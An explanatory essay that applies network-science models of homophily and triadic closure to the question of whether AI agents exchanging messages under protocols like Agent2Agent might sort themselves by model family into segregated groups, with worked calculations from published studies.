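# Homophily, triadic closure and the risk that AI agents sort themselves into closed groups

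## The argument for fragmentation and the terms it uses

Homophily is the tendency of similar people to form ties more often than dissimilar people do. Triadic closure is the tendency of two people who share a contact to form a tie with each other. Since the mid-twentieth century, sociologists have studied how both shape friendship, work and the spread of news. AI agents are programs, now usually driven by a language model, that act over many steps and can exchange messages with other agents. Some have begun to choose their own partners. If they prefer agents like themselves and meet new partners through existing ones, they might sort themselves into closed groups, as people sometimes do.

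Suppose a travel company runs an agent on one provider's model. The agent must book hotels, check visa rules and settle a disputed refund, and for each job it can consult other firms' agents, which run on models from several providers. It rates answers from its own model family a little higher, perhaps because they arrive in the form it expects, so it goes back to those agents. When it needs a new specialist, it asks its current partners for names and again picks one from its own family. Other agents do the same. After some months, most messages pass between agents of the same family, and the agents in each family rely on the same sources and repeat the same judgements.

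Some of the technology for this already exists. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) describes an open standard, Agent2Agent, under which an agent publishes an "agent card" listing its capabilities and how to reach it. Agents from other vendors can read the card and delegate work to that agent without a human setting up the connection. More than 150 organisations backed the standard by August 2026, but Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, reported that five of 22 AI firms used it. An agent that favoured agents like itself could often identify them by their provider. The card has an optional field for the provider, according to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, and A2A Protocol's *Agent Discovery in A2A* lists the provider's name among the things a client might search for in a registry of agents.

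Agents can also find partners through other partners. *A Survey of AI Agent Discovery Mechanisms* (Jimenez, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a working draft for the body that sets internet standards, describes searches in which an agent reaches one agent and follows its references to others, adding to the agents it can draw on while the task is still running.

### Five premises

The travel company's story turns into an argument for fragmentation only if five things hold:

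1. Agents choose their own ties.
2. Among the partners on offer, they favour those of their own type.
3. They meet new partners through the ones they already have.
4. The same preference governs those introductions, so that an introduction to a similar agent is likelier to become a tie than an introduction to a different one.
5. Linked agents make each other more alike, or more loyal to their group.

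Choice and preference together are enough to produce a lopsided network. Introductions are supposed to make it more lopsided over time, because an agent whose contacts are mostly similar to it hears mostly about similar candidates, then filters those by preference too. Influence between linked agents is supposed to make the imbalance last by removing the differences of opinion that might have led an agent to seek other contacts.

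Any of the five can fail while the others hold, so each needs its own test. Choice already fails in many deployments. Jimenez and colleagues describe applications that ship with a set of subagents selected by the provider, and corporate networks in which an administrator controls which agents can be found. Free-form search across the internet is only one of the arrangements they describe. Influence has modest support. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that language models went along with a majority 13.3% of the time when nothing marked the majority's identity and 16.7% of the time when it belonged to their own group. When the group was the model family, the rise was similar but not statistically significant.

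The argument depends most on the premise about introductions, and there is a directly competing claim. In *Cumulative effects of triadic closure and homophily in social networks*, Asikainen, Iñiguez and colleagues (2018) found that closure amplifies a preference for similar partners. In *On the Effect of Triadic Closure on Network Segregation*, Abebe, Immorlica and colleagues (2022) found that closure can mix a divided network. Both groups derived their results mathematically and checked them against data on real networks. Explaining how they can both be right requires more exact terms than "cliques" and "echo chambers".

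### Nodes, ties and types

A network consists of nodes and the ties between them. In the communication graph, the nodes are agents, and a tie means that two agents exchange messages, that one follows the other, or that they work together. An agent on a social platform can follow another without being followed back, but treating every tie as mutual does not affect the definitions below.

An agent's type is the attribute that makes it count as similar to or different from another agent. It might be its model family, the persona a developer wrote into its prompt, its role in a workflow, or its opinion on a question. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) treats model family as the natural group label for agents because information about it is commonly available in systems that mix models. The same network can be sharply divided by model family but thoroughly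 mixed by role, so a claim that agents segregate is incomplete unless it specifies the type.

Integration is the share of all ties that join agents of different types, and segregation is its opposite. Abebe and colleagues use the same measure. What a given value means depends on the make-up of the population. If 90 of 100 agents belong to one model family and 10 to another, about 18% of random ties will join agents of different families (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), so an integration of 0.18 shows no sorting. If the two families were the same size, about half of random ties would join different families, and 0.18 would show a marked division.

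Some researchers measure homophily by dividing the number of cross-type ties by the number that random mixing would give. *Learning to Make Friends* (2025), which simulates language-model agents forming ties, uses this ratio. A value below 1 indicates homophily, 1 indicates random mixing, and anything above 1 indicates more ties between unlike agents than chance would give. Researchers often make the same comparison in studies of people. *Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001) cites a study of American schools in which third-graders had two thirds as many cross-race friendships as chance would predict, and middle-school pupils had only a tenth as many.

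### Three senses of homophily

*Birds of a Feather* is the standard review of homophily. McPherson and colleagues trace the term to a 1954 study of friendship by Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton, and they collect evidence of the pattern in marriage, advice, work and acquaintance. They distinguish baseline homophily, which follows from how many people of each kind are available, from "inbreeding" homophily, which is any homophily above that baseline. They add that inbreeding homophily does not show what people prefer, because workplaces, neighbourhoods and voluntary associations can also produce it.

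Kossinets and Watts (2009), in *Origins of Homophily in an Evolving Social Network*, distinguish choice homophily from induced homophily, a distinction that matters more for AI agents. In choice homophily, an agent prefers its own type and picks it more often than the mix of available partners would explain. Induced homophily results from that mix. In their example, most teachers at a high school are women and most staff at an investment bank are men, so friendships at work will be largely between people of the same sex even if every employee picks colleagues without regard to sex. Observed homophily is the share of same-type ties in a network, whatever the cause.

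As in the office example, a firm that buys all its agents from one provider will have an internal communication graph made up entirely of same-family ties, even if no agent has any preference about model families. Researchers who have only the finished graph must estimate preference as whatever remains after accounting for opportunity, which is how Kossinets and Watts formally define it. With AI agents, an experimenter can measure preference more directly by offering an agent a fixed menu of partners and recording its choice.

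Linked agents may also be similar because the link made them so. Kossinets and Watts set this possibility aside because the attributes they studied, such as age and gender, were fixed or hardly changed during the period they observed. The same reasoning applies to an agent's model family, at least until its operator swaps the model, but not to its opinions, so the premise about influence needs separate evidence.

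### Closure and its raw material

The idea of closure entered network research when Rapoport (1953) tried to explain a failed prediction. *Spread of information through a population with socio-structural bias* applied a formula for a random network to data on how information had travelled through a population. Fitted to the first observations, the formula predicted a much faster spread than had taken place. Rapoport's explanation was that the likely contacts of two people who are in contact overlap strongly, so much of the retelling reaches people who have already heard. He called this the assumption of transitivity. With this assumption added, the formula predicted too slow a spread.

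Granovetter (1973), in *The Strength of Weak Ties*, credited Rapoport's work as a major stimulus and turned the overlap into a claim about triads. He argued that if A has strong ties to both B and C, the least likely case is that B and C have no tie at all. He called this case the forbidden triad and, for the sake of argument, supposed that it never occurs. He gave several reasons why it is unlikely. Two people who each spend a lot of time with A will probably meet. Strong ties tend to join similar people, so B and C, who both resemble A, probably resemble each other. And it is a strain to be indifferent to a good friend's good friend. Easley and Kleinberg (2010), in the textbook chapter *Strong and Weak Ties*, give similar reasons, which they label opportunity, trust and incentive.

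These reasons differ in how much they depend on type. If B and C meet simply because A knows them both, their types play no part in whether they meet. This is unbiased closure, in which every open pair is equally likely to close. But type matters a good deal if B and C get along because they are alike. Closure is then biased, meaning that pairs of the same type are more likely to close.

A wedge consists of two agents who share a contact but have no tie to each other. Closure adds the missing tie, which turns the wedge into a triangle. A wedge is cross-type if its two unlinked agents differ in type, regardless of the type of the contact they share. For example, if a Claude agent and a Gemini agent both consult the same GPT agent but not each other, they form a cross-type wedge, and closing it adds a cross-type tie.

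The usual measure of closure is the clustering coefficient. For a single node, this is the share of pairs of its contacts that have a tie to each other. Easley and Kleinberg give the example of a node with four friends, and so six pairs of friends. At first one pair is linked, which gives a coefficient of 1/6; later three are, which gives 1/2. The coefficient for the network is the average over all nodes, and the calculation does not use their types.

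### A model with two probabilities

The simplest mathematical model of a network with types is the stochastic block model. Its nodes are already sorted into types, and each pair is tied, independently of all other pairs, with probability *p* if the two nodes are of the same type and *q* if they are of different types. Abebe and colleagues say that the network has homophily exactly when *p* is greater than *q*.

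Suppose a network has 100 agents, 50 of each type, with *p* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.1. There are 2,450 possible same-type pairs and 2,500 possible cross-type pairs, so the expected number of ties is 735 within types and 250 across them. Integration is 250/985, or about 0.25. For two large types of equal size, integration is approximately *q*/(*p* + *q*).

The model describes a pattern but not its cause. *p* can exceed *q* because agents prefer their own type or because an operator has put similar agents in the same place. The model also has no closure, since each tie forms independently of the others. Triangles still appear, and in this example the average clustering coefficient is about 0.22, slightly above the 0.20 probability that two randomly chosen agents have a tie. This is because an agent's contacts are mostly of one type, and agents of the same type are more likely to link. A small excess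 of triangles is therefore poor evidence of closure. The model is useful because it provides a divided network to which a theorist can add closure and see what changes.

### What "cliques" runs together

In graph theory, a clique is a group in which every member has a tie to every other. In ordinary speech, the word also suggests that the members are alike and that they exclude outsiders. These properties are separate, which can be shown with two networks that each have four agents of type A and four of type B.

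In the first network, the four A agents form a square. Each is tied to its two neighbours but not to the agent diagonally opposite. The B agents form another square, and a single tie joins a corner of one square to a corner of the other. One of the nine ties is therefore between types, so integration is 1/9, or 0.11. The clustering coefficient is zero because no agent has two contacts who are tied to each other.

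In the second network, each square contains two A agents and two B agents, and ties along both diagonals connect all four to one another. No ties connect the two squares. Each square has six ties, four of them between an A and a B, so integration is 8/12, or 0.67. Every agent has three contacts, and all three pairs among them are linked, so the clustering coefficient is 1.

| | First network | Second network |
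|---|---|---|
| Integration | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| Clustering coefficient | 0 | 1 |
| Separate parts | 1 | 2 |
| Assortativity by type | 0.78 | −0.33 |
| Modularity, taking each square as a group | 0.39 | 0.50 |

The first network is connected but heavily segregated by type, and it has no triangles. The second consists entirely of triangles and has split into two separate parts, although its types mix more than they would by chance. Only the second contains cliques of more than two agents in the strict sense, and those cliques are unrelated to type.

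The last two rows use measures that are common in studies of agent networks. Assortativity compares the share of same-type ties with the share expected if the ties were reshuffled at random while each agent kept its number of contacts. It is 1 when all ties stay within types, 0 when mixing is random, and negative when ties between types are more common than chance would produce. In both networks each type has half of all tie-ends, so the expected share is one half. In the first network 8/9 of ties are same-type, which is seven ninths of the way from one half to 1, so its assortativity is 7/9. For traits measured on a scale, such as a personality score, assortativity is the correlation between the scores at the two ends of a tie.

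For any division of a network into groups, modularity is the share of ties found inside the groups minus the share expected there. For the second network, it is 1 − 1/2. Researchers usually use an algorithm to search for the division with the highest modularity, and the groups it finds may match types or mix them. High modularity therefore indicates that communities exist, but researchers have to check separately who is in them.

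Modularity can be mistaken for sorting by kind outside toy examples too. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), language-model agents that were free to choose their contacts formed networks with a modularity of 0.43, which is typical of human social networks. But the agents showed no preference for others from their own region and only weak assortativity by personality.

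Fragmentation is the breaking of a network into parts with few or no ties between them. Complete disconnection is a strict standard. Granovetter remarked that few real networks include wholly self-contained cliques, and in the first network above one tie is enough to prevent a split. Such a tie is a bridge, the only route between the agents on its two sides. A bridge may carry very little communication, and if the agent at either end stops replying, the A agents and the B agents lose all contact. The definition therefore includes "few ties" as well as "none", and a count of separate parts can miss a network that would split if one tie broke.

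## How closure can amplify a preference for similar partners

Two groups can separate almost completely without closure, even if no one wants the separation. Schelling (1971), in *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, placed 35 stars and 35 zeros in a random line and counted each as satisfied if at least half of its eight nearest neighbours were of its own kind. Strict alternation would have satisfied everyone. In the random line, 26 members were dissatisfied, and each moved in turn to the nearest spot where it would be satisfied. Some of these moves left satisfied neighbours dissatisfied, and they moved too. After two rounds everyone was satisfied, but the line consisted of six solid blocks, and 81.5% of neighbours were alike.

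The outcome depends heavily on how many similar neighbours the members want. On a checkerboard, like neighbours outnumbered unlike ones by less than 1.5 to 1 when members wanted about a third of their neighbours to be like themselves, and by four to one or more when they wanted half. When members demand more, more of them move at the start, each one that moves gathers more neighbours like itself, and these moves drive out more members who were content. Schelling concluded that an observer usually cannot infer individual motives from the overall pattern.

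Group size also affects how many of an agent's contacts share its type, because it determines who is available. Suppose an agent meets candidates at random and accepts its own type three times as readily as the other. If its type makes up a tenth of the population, it meets nine unlike candidates for every like one, so a quarter of its contacts will be of its own type. For an agent in the majority with the same preference, the share will be 96%.

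Schelling's minorities clustered much more than this, because their members could look for a better place instead of waiting for chance meetings. The smaller the minority, the fewer places had enough of its members together at the start, and the other members moved to those few places. With twice as many stars as zeros and a requirement that about a third of each member's neighbours be of its own kind, the zeros went from having half as many like neighbours as unlike ones to having twice as many.

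Schelling also noticed that people hear about vacancies through people they know. Professors looking for a house ask other professors, so they hear about houses in neighbourhoods where professors already live. His simulations left this out and let anyone who wanted to move see every vacant spot. Closure restricts new ties in a similar way to word of mouth, because people meet through those they already know.

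### Preference and opportunity in a university's email

Kossinets and Watts studied this process in the email logs of a large American university. They followed 30,396 students, staff and affiliates for an academic year and treated two people as tied if each had emailed the other in the previous 60 days. They also counted each pair's matches on six attributes: gender, age, status, academic field, year, and whether the person came from the United States.

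Each additional match multiplied the odds of a new tie by about 1.9, so two people who matched on all six attributes were about 50 times as likely to form a tie as two who matched on none. Most of this apparent preference disappeared when Kossinets and Watts compared pairs with similar opportunities to meet. Among people who already shared a contact, each match multiplied the odds by only 1.3, so a full match made a tie about four times as likely as no match. Among people who belonged to the same group, as judged by how many mass mailings they both received, similarity made almost no difference. Most new ties formed in these two settings, with about 60% closing a wedge between people who already shared a contact, about 30% joining members of the same group, and some doing both.

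To find out why people who shared a contact were so alike, Kossinets and Watts looked at how pairs came to share one. Each matching attribute also multiplied the odds of this, by about 1.6, or by about 1.2 for pairs who were already only three steps apart. The similarity came partly from people's choices and partly from the narrower circles in which they were choosing. A tie between two similar people brings their other contacts within reach of each other. Those contacts are also more similar than average, so people next choose from a less varied set of candidates.

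Kossinets and Watts speculated that even a fairly weak preference would grow in this way over many rounds. They did not measure the growth, and they wrote that it would take simulations to find out how weak a preference could be and still produce strong sorting.

Social media offer a recent case of induced homophily. Quintana-Mathé, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Who Follows Whom*, found that partisanship played a relatively minor role in whom Americans followed. But users tended to follow people who lived nearby, which led them to follow people of their own race and party.

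### A model of preference and introduction

Asikainen and colleagues, whose 2018 preprint appeared in a journal in 2020, built the kind of simulation that Kossinets and Watts had asked for. Their model has two types of agent, whose types never change, and starts from a random network. It then repeats four steps:

1. Pick an agent at random. This is the focal agent.
2. Propose a candidate. With probability *c*, the candidate is a contact of one of the focal agent's contacts. Otherwise it is a random member of the population.
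3. Accept the candidate with probability *s* if it is of the focal agent's type, and with probability 1 − *s* if it is not.
4. If the focal agent accepts, add the tie and drop one of its old ties at random. If it refuses, change nothing.

The parameter *s* measures choice homophily. At 0.5 an agent has no preference, and at 0.75 it accepts its own type three times as readily as the other. The parameter *c* measures how much agents depend on introductions. The random candidates in step 2 stand for every other way of meeting. Agents apply the test in step 3 to introduced candidates as well as to strangers, so closure in this model is biased. The result may depend on this assumption.

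The university data suggest that dropping old ties at random is a reasonable simplification. Kossinets and Watts found that ties between people who matched on nothing were only about 1.2 times as likely to lapse as ties between people who matched on everything.

For an AI agent, *c* would be the share of candidates it reaches through its current partners' references. An agent that found all its candidates in a public registry would have a *c* of zero, although its searches would hardly be random if it filtered them by provider.

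The probability that a focal agent of type *a* gains a tie to an agent of type *b* in one round is

M_ab = [c(T²)_ab + (1 − c)n_b] S_ab

T_ab is the share of type-*a* agents' ties that lead to type *b*, and (T²)_ab is the probability that two steps along ties from a type-*a* agent end at type *b*. The share of *b* agents in the population is n_b. The bracket is therefore the probability that the candidate is of type *b*. S_ab is the probability that the focal agent accepts the candidate, which is *s* if they are of the same type and 1 − *s* if they are not.

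The network stops changing, on average, when the ties that agents add have the same mix as the ties they drop. Agents drop ties at random, so the same-type share of dropped ties is just the same-type share of existing ties, T_aa. The same-type share of added ties is M_aa/(M_aa + M_ab). If the two groups are equal in size and behave alike, a single number *T* describes both, and the resting point satisfies

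T = M_aa/(M_aa + M_ab)

Without closure, half of all candidates are of the agent's own type, and the equation reduces to *T* = *s*, so the amount of sorting exactly matches the strength of the preference. A chain reaction like the one in Schelling's line appears in this model only once closure is added.

The effect of closure depends on how often an introduction leads to the agent's own type. An introduction follows two ties, and it ends at the starting type if both ties stay within a type or both cross between types, which has probability *T*² + (1 − *T*)². Suppose that *s* = 0.75 and that the network has settled at *T* = 0.75 without closure. Now let half of all candidates come through introductions. An introduced candidate shares the agent's type with probability 0.75² + 0.25², or 0.625, and a random one with probability 0.5, so about 56% of all candidates share the agent's type. After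 the agents apply their preference, about 79% of new ties are within types.

As those ties replace old ones, *T* rises, and introductions lead to an agent's own type even more often. At *T* = 0.79 they do so 67% of the time, and 81% of new ties are within types. Each further rise in *T* is smaller, and *T* levels off at about 0.82. By then integration, which is 1 − *T* for equal groups, has fallen from 0.25 to 0.18.

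Closure amplifies a milder preference very little. At *s* = 0.6, *T* rises only from 0.60 to about 0.61 when half of all candidates come through introductions. The table shows the resting point for several values, assuming the two groups stay symmetrical.

| Preference *s* | *T* at *c* = 0 | *T* at *c* = 0.5 | *T* at *c* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
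| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The reason is that the chance of an introduction leading to the agent's own type depends on the square of the existing imbalance: *T*² + (1 − *T*)² = ½ + ½(2*T* − 1)². When 60% of ties are within types, an introduction leads to the agent's own type 52% of the time, close to a random draw. When 90% of ties are within types, it does so 82% of the time. Closure therefore amplifies sorting that is already pronounced but has little effect when sorting is slight. This weakens the speculation that a weak preference is enough, at least for groups of equal size and moderate amounts of closure.

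In all of these cases, introductions are less one-sided than the ties they pass through (52% compared with 60%, and 82% compared with 90%). Asikainen and colleagues point out that closure without any preference could not maintain existing sorting, let alone increase it. The amplification needs both the introductions and the preference applied to them, unless the two groups have already lost all contact.

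### When every new tie comes from an introduction

If *c* is 1, agents meet others only through their contacts, and a moderate preference is enough to split the network. Asikainen and colleagues show that two completely separate groups become the stable outcome once *s* reaches 2/3, where agents accept their own type twice as readily as the other.

To find the threshold, suppose a network has almost split, with only one tie in 100 still joining the two types. An introduction can reach the other type by crossing on either its first or second step, so about two introductions in 100 are cross-type. If agents accept their own type twice as readily, that number is halved, so about one new tie in 100 is cross-type and the share stays the same. With a weaker preference the share grows, and with a stronger one it shrinks towards zero. At *s* = 0.75, about 0.7 new ties in 100 are cross-type, and the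 share keeps falling from there.

Once the last tie between the two types is gone, no introduction can connect the two groups. Agents would then never meet anyone of the other type, so the split would last even if they lost their preference for similar partners entirely.

A small supply of other meetings prevents this. At *s* = 0.75 and *c* = 0.9, where one candidate in ten is random, the equation gives *T* = 0.95, so the groups are heavily segregated but one tie in 20 still joins them. Kossinets and Watts suggested this as one reason the university's network had not broken up into separate homogeneous parts. A small fraction of its new ties always joined people who were far apart in the network, which is enough to keep even a very large network connected. They also suggested that people who are already close have little room to become closer, and that university staff have to write to some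 colleagues to do their jobs, regardless of similarity. Similarly, an AI agent might have to contact a particular specialist to complete a task, whatever the specialist's provider.

### Core, periphery and dependence on the past

The calculations so far assume that both groups end up equally inward-looking, but they may not when *c* is high. At *c* = 0.9, with groups of the same size and the same preference, Asikainen and colleagues found that for values of *s* between 0.56 and 0.70 one group becomes a core and the other a periphery. Agents in both groups then have ties mostly to agents in the core, even though those in the periphery prefer their own type.

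In the solution for *s* = 0.6, about 86% of a core agent's contacts are of its own type, compared with about 29% of a peripheral agent's. The average core agent also has about five times as many contacts as the average peripheral agent, which sustains the arrangement. Because most ties lead to core agents, a peripheral agent that asks any of its contacts for an introduction will probably meet a core agent. It would accept an agent of its own type more readily, but it is seldom introduced to one.

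In such a network, about 23% of ties join the two types, compared with 37% if both groups had remained symmetrical. The network has become more segregated by this measure of integration, but the measure doesn't show how unequal the two groups' positions are. Most contacts of peripheral agents are cross-type, so these agents would hear a good deal from the core, while the core would hear very little from them. If the types were model families, one family's agents would depend on the other's for most of their exchanges, and the two families would have very unequal influence on each other.

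Amplification takes only a few rounds, while the drift to a core and a periphery takes hundreds. A round gives each tie one chance of replacement on average. A network at *c* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.6 first moves quickly to a state in which both groups have about 63% of their ties within their own type. This state is only weakly unstable, so the network stays near it until chance fluctuations or a small initial advantage tip it one way. Asikainen and colleagues suggest that real networks may be in this intermediate stage, slowly moving towards the dominance of one group.

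In *Homophily in friendship choice during an early life transition*, Kempnich, Wölfer and colleagues (2026) followed two groups of new university students and found that they had sorted themselves by similarity on two thirds of 16 traits within one term. Little changed afterwards. The model's fast stage could explain this, but so could a strong preference for similar people in the students' first choices, with no amplification by closure. Kempnich and colleagues interpret it the second way.

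The model can have more than one stable state for the same parameters, so its outcome can depend on its history, which physicists call hysteresis. Suppose one provider's agents arrive first on a network and become its core, and a second provider's agents later reach the same number and have the same preferences. In the model, the first provider's agents stay at the core, but the second provider's agents would hold that position if the history were reversed.

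An intervention that reduces preference slightly, say from 0.65 to 0.60 at *c* = 0.9, would therefore leave the same group in the core. Asikainen and colleagues conclude that measures to reduce segregation should come before the network has settled, since later ones may need to be much larger. They base this advice on the model and did not test it on a real network.

### Estimating preference from real networks

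The model also works in reverse. Given the proportions of ties within and between two groups, and an assumed value of *c*, one can calculate the preference that would keep those proportions stable. Asikainen and colleagues did this for five networks of people or their blogs. They did not know the true amount of closure, so they compared the estimates with no closure (*c* = 0) and with only closure (*c* = 1). Each cell in the last two columns gives the smaller group's value first.

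| Network | Types | Nodes | *s* if *c* = 0 | *s* if *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political blogs | party | 1,224 | 0.909 / 0.902 | 0.665 / 0.664 |
| Facebook friends at one university | class | 14,086 | 0.734 / 0.748 | 0.649 / 0.633 |
| Primary-school contacts | gender | 212 | 0.656 / 0.605 | 0.595 / 0.602 |
| Last.fm friends | gender | 188,672 | 0.621 / 0.540 | 0.588 / 0.550 |
| Mobile phone calls | gender | 2,173,030 | 0.555 / 0.526 | 0.540 / 0.535 |

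The difference is largest for the political blogs, a 2005 collection of liberal and conservative American blogs with a tie wherever one blog linked to another on its front page. The observed division implies that bloggers accepted their own side about ten times as readily as the other if there was no closure, but only twice as readily if closure was the only source of candidates. At *c* = 0.5, the equation for equal groups gives an *s* of about 0.83, or roughly five times as readily. All three cases produce the same network, so we cannot tell from the links between the blogs how partisan the bloggers' choices were.

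In the Last.fm and phone networks, allowing for closure lowers the estimated preference for similar partners in the smaller, female group but slightly raises it in the larger, male group. Closure can therefore make a group's preference look weaker or stronger than it is. The changes in both networks are small, as the model predicts for networks with little sorting to amplify.

The estimates for *c* = 1 need particular care because, with closure alone, the model separates the groups completely at *s* = 2/3. Any network that is strongly but not completely divided will therefore produce an estimate near that value. Asikainen and colleagues also fitted the model to Facebook networks from 100 American universities, comparing two classes at each. Without closure, the estimates were 0.77 and 0.79 for the two Berkeley classes, and 0.91 and 0.95 for the two at Duke. With closure alone, all four fell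 between 0.64 and 0.67. The estimate of 0.67 for the political blogs therefore reflects the model's threshold more than the bloggers' preferences.

All of these estimates assume that the network has reached a stable state, that no other mechanism affects it, and that each person's type is fixed. The last assumption is more reasonable for university class than for political opinion. The procedure also matches only the proportions of ties within and between groups, and does not check whether the model reproduces other features of the network, such as its clustering. The fits therefore show how much of the sorting could be due to closure if the model were right, but they do not test the model itself.

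Better evidence on the strength of closure would narrow the range. The finding that 60% of new email ties closed a wedge does not establish a high *c*, because some of those people would have met anyway. People with a mutual contact may also have shared interests or more chances to meet, as the Oxford Internet Institute's *The invisible handshake* explains. Mohsen Mosleh, Dean Eckles and David Rand separated these causes in a field experiment on social media, *Tendencies toward triadic closure* (2025). They found that a minimal cue indicating a potential mutual follower made a new tie more likely, especially if the person had interacted more with that follower. But the effect was substantially smaller than earlier observational studies would suggest. This result does not give a value for *c*, which also depends on who comes to an agent's attention, but it suggests that estimates based on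 closure alone are an outer limit.

A more recent model casts doubt on how general the amplification is. In *Network inequality through preferential attachment, triadic closure, and homophily*, Bachmann, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2026) simulated a network that grows to 5,000 nodes, a fifth of them in a minority. Each newcomer makes three ties, the first with someone from the whole network and the others with someone from either the whole network or its friends of friends. In one version, the newcomer applies the same preference for its own group in both places, as in the model of Asikainen and colleagues. In this version, raising the share of ties that came from friends of friends did not increase segregation.

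Bachmann and colleagues called this surprising. They ruled out the explanation that the attraction of popular nodes had masked the effect, because the result was the same without that attraction. Another possible explanation is that nodes in their model choose only once, on arrival, and never replace a tie. In the model of Asikainen and colleagues, agents repeatedly replace ties, choosing from a set of candidates that earlier rounds have made more one-sided, so the amplification builds up. If this difference is the reason, AI agents that change partners with every task would be more exposed to amplification than agents that keep their original partners.

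## How closure can mix a divided network

In the model of Asikainen and colleagues, agents prefer similar partners both when they meet strangers and when a mutual contact introduces them. Abebe and colleagues studied unbiased closure, which ignores type, and found that it makes a homophilous network less segregated.

They found that triadic closure can reduce segregation, even though friends of friends tend to be similar. This is possible because closure only links friends of friends who have no tie yet. In a homophilous network, many similar pairs already have one, so a disproportionate number of the remaining pairs are dissimilar. Suppose the travel company's agent already works with most of the agents from its own model family that its partners know. If it asks those partners for new names, many will be agents from other families.

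### Closing one random wedge

Abebe and colleagues started with the stochastic block model, where ties form with probability *p* within types and *q* between them. They chose one wedge at random, closed it, and compared integration before and after. They proved (Theorem 2.1) that, for large enough groups, closing the wedge raises expected integration if and only if *p* is greater than *q*. The result holds for any number of types and for groups of unequal size.

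A new tie raises integration if it is more likely to be cross-type than the ties already in the network. The proof therefore compares the mix of wedges with the mix of existing ties. For two large groups of equal size, again with *p* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.1, cross-type ties make up 25% of existing ties.

Two agents of the same type share a given contact with probability *p*² if the contact is also of their type, and *q*² if it is not. Two agents of different types share any given contact with probability *pq*, because one tie must be same-type and the other cross-type. The expected number of shared contacts is therefore proportional to *p*² + *q*² = 0.10 for a same-type pair and 2*pq* = 0.06 for a cross-type pair. A wedge also requires that the pair have no tie, so the expected number of wedges is proportional to 0.10 × 0.7 = 0.070 for a same-type pair and 0.06 × 0.9 = 0.054 for a cross-type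 pair. About 44% of wedges are cross-type, so closing one at random tends to raise integration above 25%.

In the earlier example of 100 agents with 985 ties, one closure raises expected integration by only about 0.0002. Closing 100 wedges would raise integration from 0.25 to about 0.27 if the mix of wedges stayed roughly the same. *Triadic Closure Alleviates Network Segregation*, an earlier workshop paper by Abebe, Immorlica and colleagues, noted that the result also covers many simultaneous closures, provided their number grows more slowly than the network.

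The rise from 25% to 44% has two causes. The larger is that paths of two ties are less one-sided than single ties, as they were in the model of Asikainen and colleagues. If we count all these paths, including those whose ends already have a tie, 0.06/(0.10 + 0.06), or 37.5%, join different types. The smaller cause, which is the one in the intuition, is that we leave out the pairs that already have a tie. This raises the share from 37.5% to 44%, which is only a third of the total rise. In a sparse network, leaving out these pairs adds almost nothing. With *p* = 0.003 and *q* = 0.001, 25% of ties are still cross-type, and so are 37.5% of wedges.

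The two causes also give a short proof for two equal groups. Wedges are more often cross-type than ties are when

2*p*²(1 − *q*) > (*p*² + *q*²)(1 − *p*)

If *p* is greater than *q*, then 2*p*² is greater than *p*² + *q*², and 1 − *q* is greater than 1 − *p*, so the inequality holds. If *p* is smaller than *q*, both comparisons reverse and the inequality fails.

### Absolute and relative effects

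In a network this divided, almost any new tie might raise integration, so Abebe and colleagues distinguished two effects of closure. The absolute effect is the change in integration when a random wedge closes. The relative effect is the difference between that change and the change from adding a tie some other way, such as linking a random pair of unlinked agents.

In the example, about 56% of missing ties are cross-type (0.9/(0.7 + 0.9)), so adding a missing tie at random increases integration more than closing a random wedge does. Theorem 2.2 extends this to every homophilous block model with large enough groups, so the effect of closure relative to adding random ties is negative whenever *p* is greater than *q*. Corollary 2.3 covers groups of equal size, where this relative effect is neutral if *p* equals *q* and negative if *p* is greater.

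Both methods choose only from pairs without a tie, so leaving out linked pairs gives closure no advantage. The remaining difference is that a wedge requires a shared contact, and agents of the same type share more contacts. For two equal groups, *p*² + *q*² exceeds 2*pq* by (*p* − *q*)², which is positive unless *p* and *q* are equal.

The absolute and relative effects have opposite signs because the 44% is higher than the cross-type share of existing ties (25%) but lower than the cross-type share of missing ties (56%). An operator can use the absolute effect to judge whether type-blind introductions would make its agents' network more or less divided. The relative effect matters if the operator can choose between offering introductions and matching agents at random.

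However, agents that prefer their own type would not choose strangers at random. Abebe and colleagues also considered a homophilous random tie, for which each missing same-type tie is γ times as likely to form as each missing cross-type tie. With γ = 3, the new tie in the example is cross-type 30% of the time, compared with 44% when a random wedge is closed. The two methods produce cross-type ties equally often at γ = 1.67, and closure produces them more often at any higher γ.

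For any γ, Theorem 2.4 gives the range of *p*/*q* over which closure integrates the network at least as well as a homophilous random tie. With two equal groups, closure and the random tie are equivalent when γ is the average of *p*/*q* and *q*/*p*, which is always less than *p*/*q* in a homophilous network. So if agents keep choosing strangers with a preference as strong as *p*/*q*, closing a random wedge does more for integration than adding another such tie.

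Unequal groups reduce closure's advantage. The table gives the share of ties or wedges that are cross-type, with *p* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.1 in both populations.

| | Two equal groups | Groups of 90% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Existing ties | 25% | 7% |
| Wedges | 44% | 9% |
| Missing ties | 56% | 22% |

In the unequal population, closing a random wedge has the same effect as adding a random tie with γ = 2.7, compared with 1.67 for equal groups. Where one provider's agents greatly outnumber another's, type-blind introductions would still mix the network, but only slightly. Abebe and colleagues found the same pattern across a range of group sizes, and closure did better in this comparison when there were more types. Their simulations matched these predictions even in fairly small networks.

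### The position of a minority

A network can have many cross-type ties and still leave a minority badly placed. Abebe and colleagues also looked at eigenvector centrality, which gives an agent a high score if its contacts have high scores. For two groups of unequal size, they divided the minority's average score by the majority's. This ratio is about 0.37 in the population above, which is split 90% to 10%.

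Closing a random wedge raises the ratio if and only if *p* is greater than *q*. In a homophilous network, adding a uniformly random tie always raises it more than closure does, as with integration. Closure raises it more than a homophilous random tie does once γ passes a threshold, which is about 2.9 in this example and never exceeds *p*/*q*.

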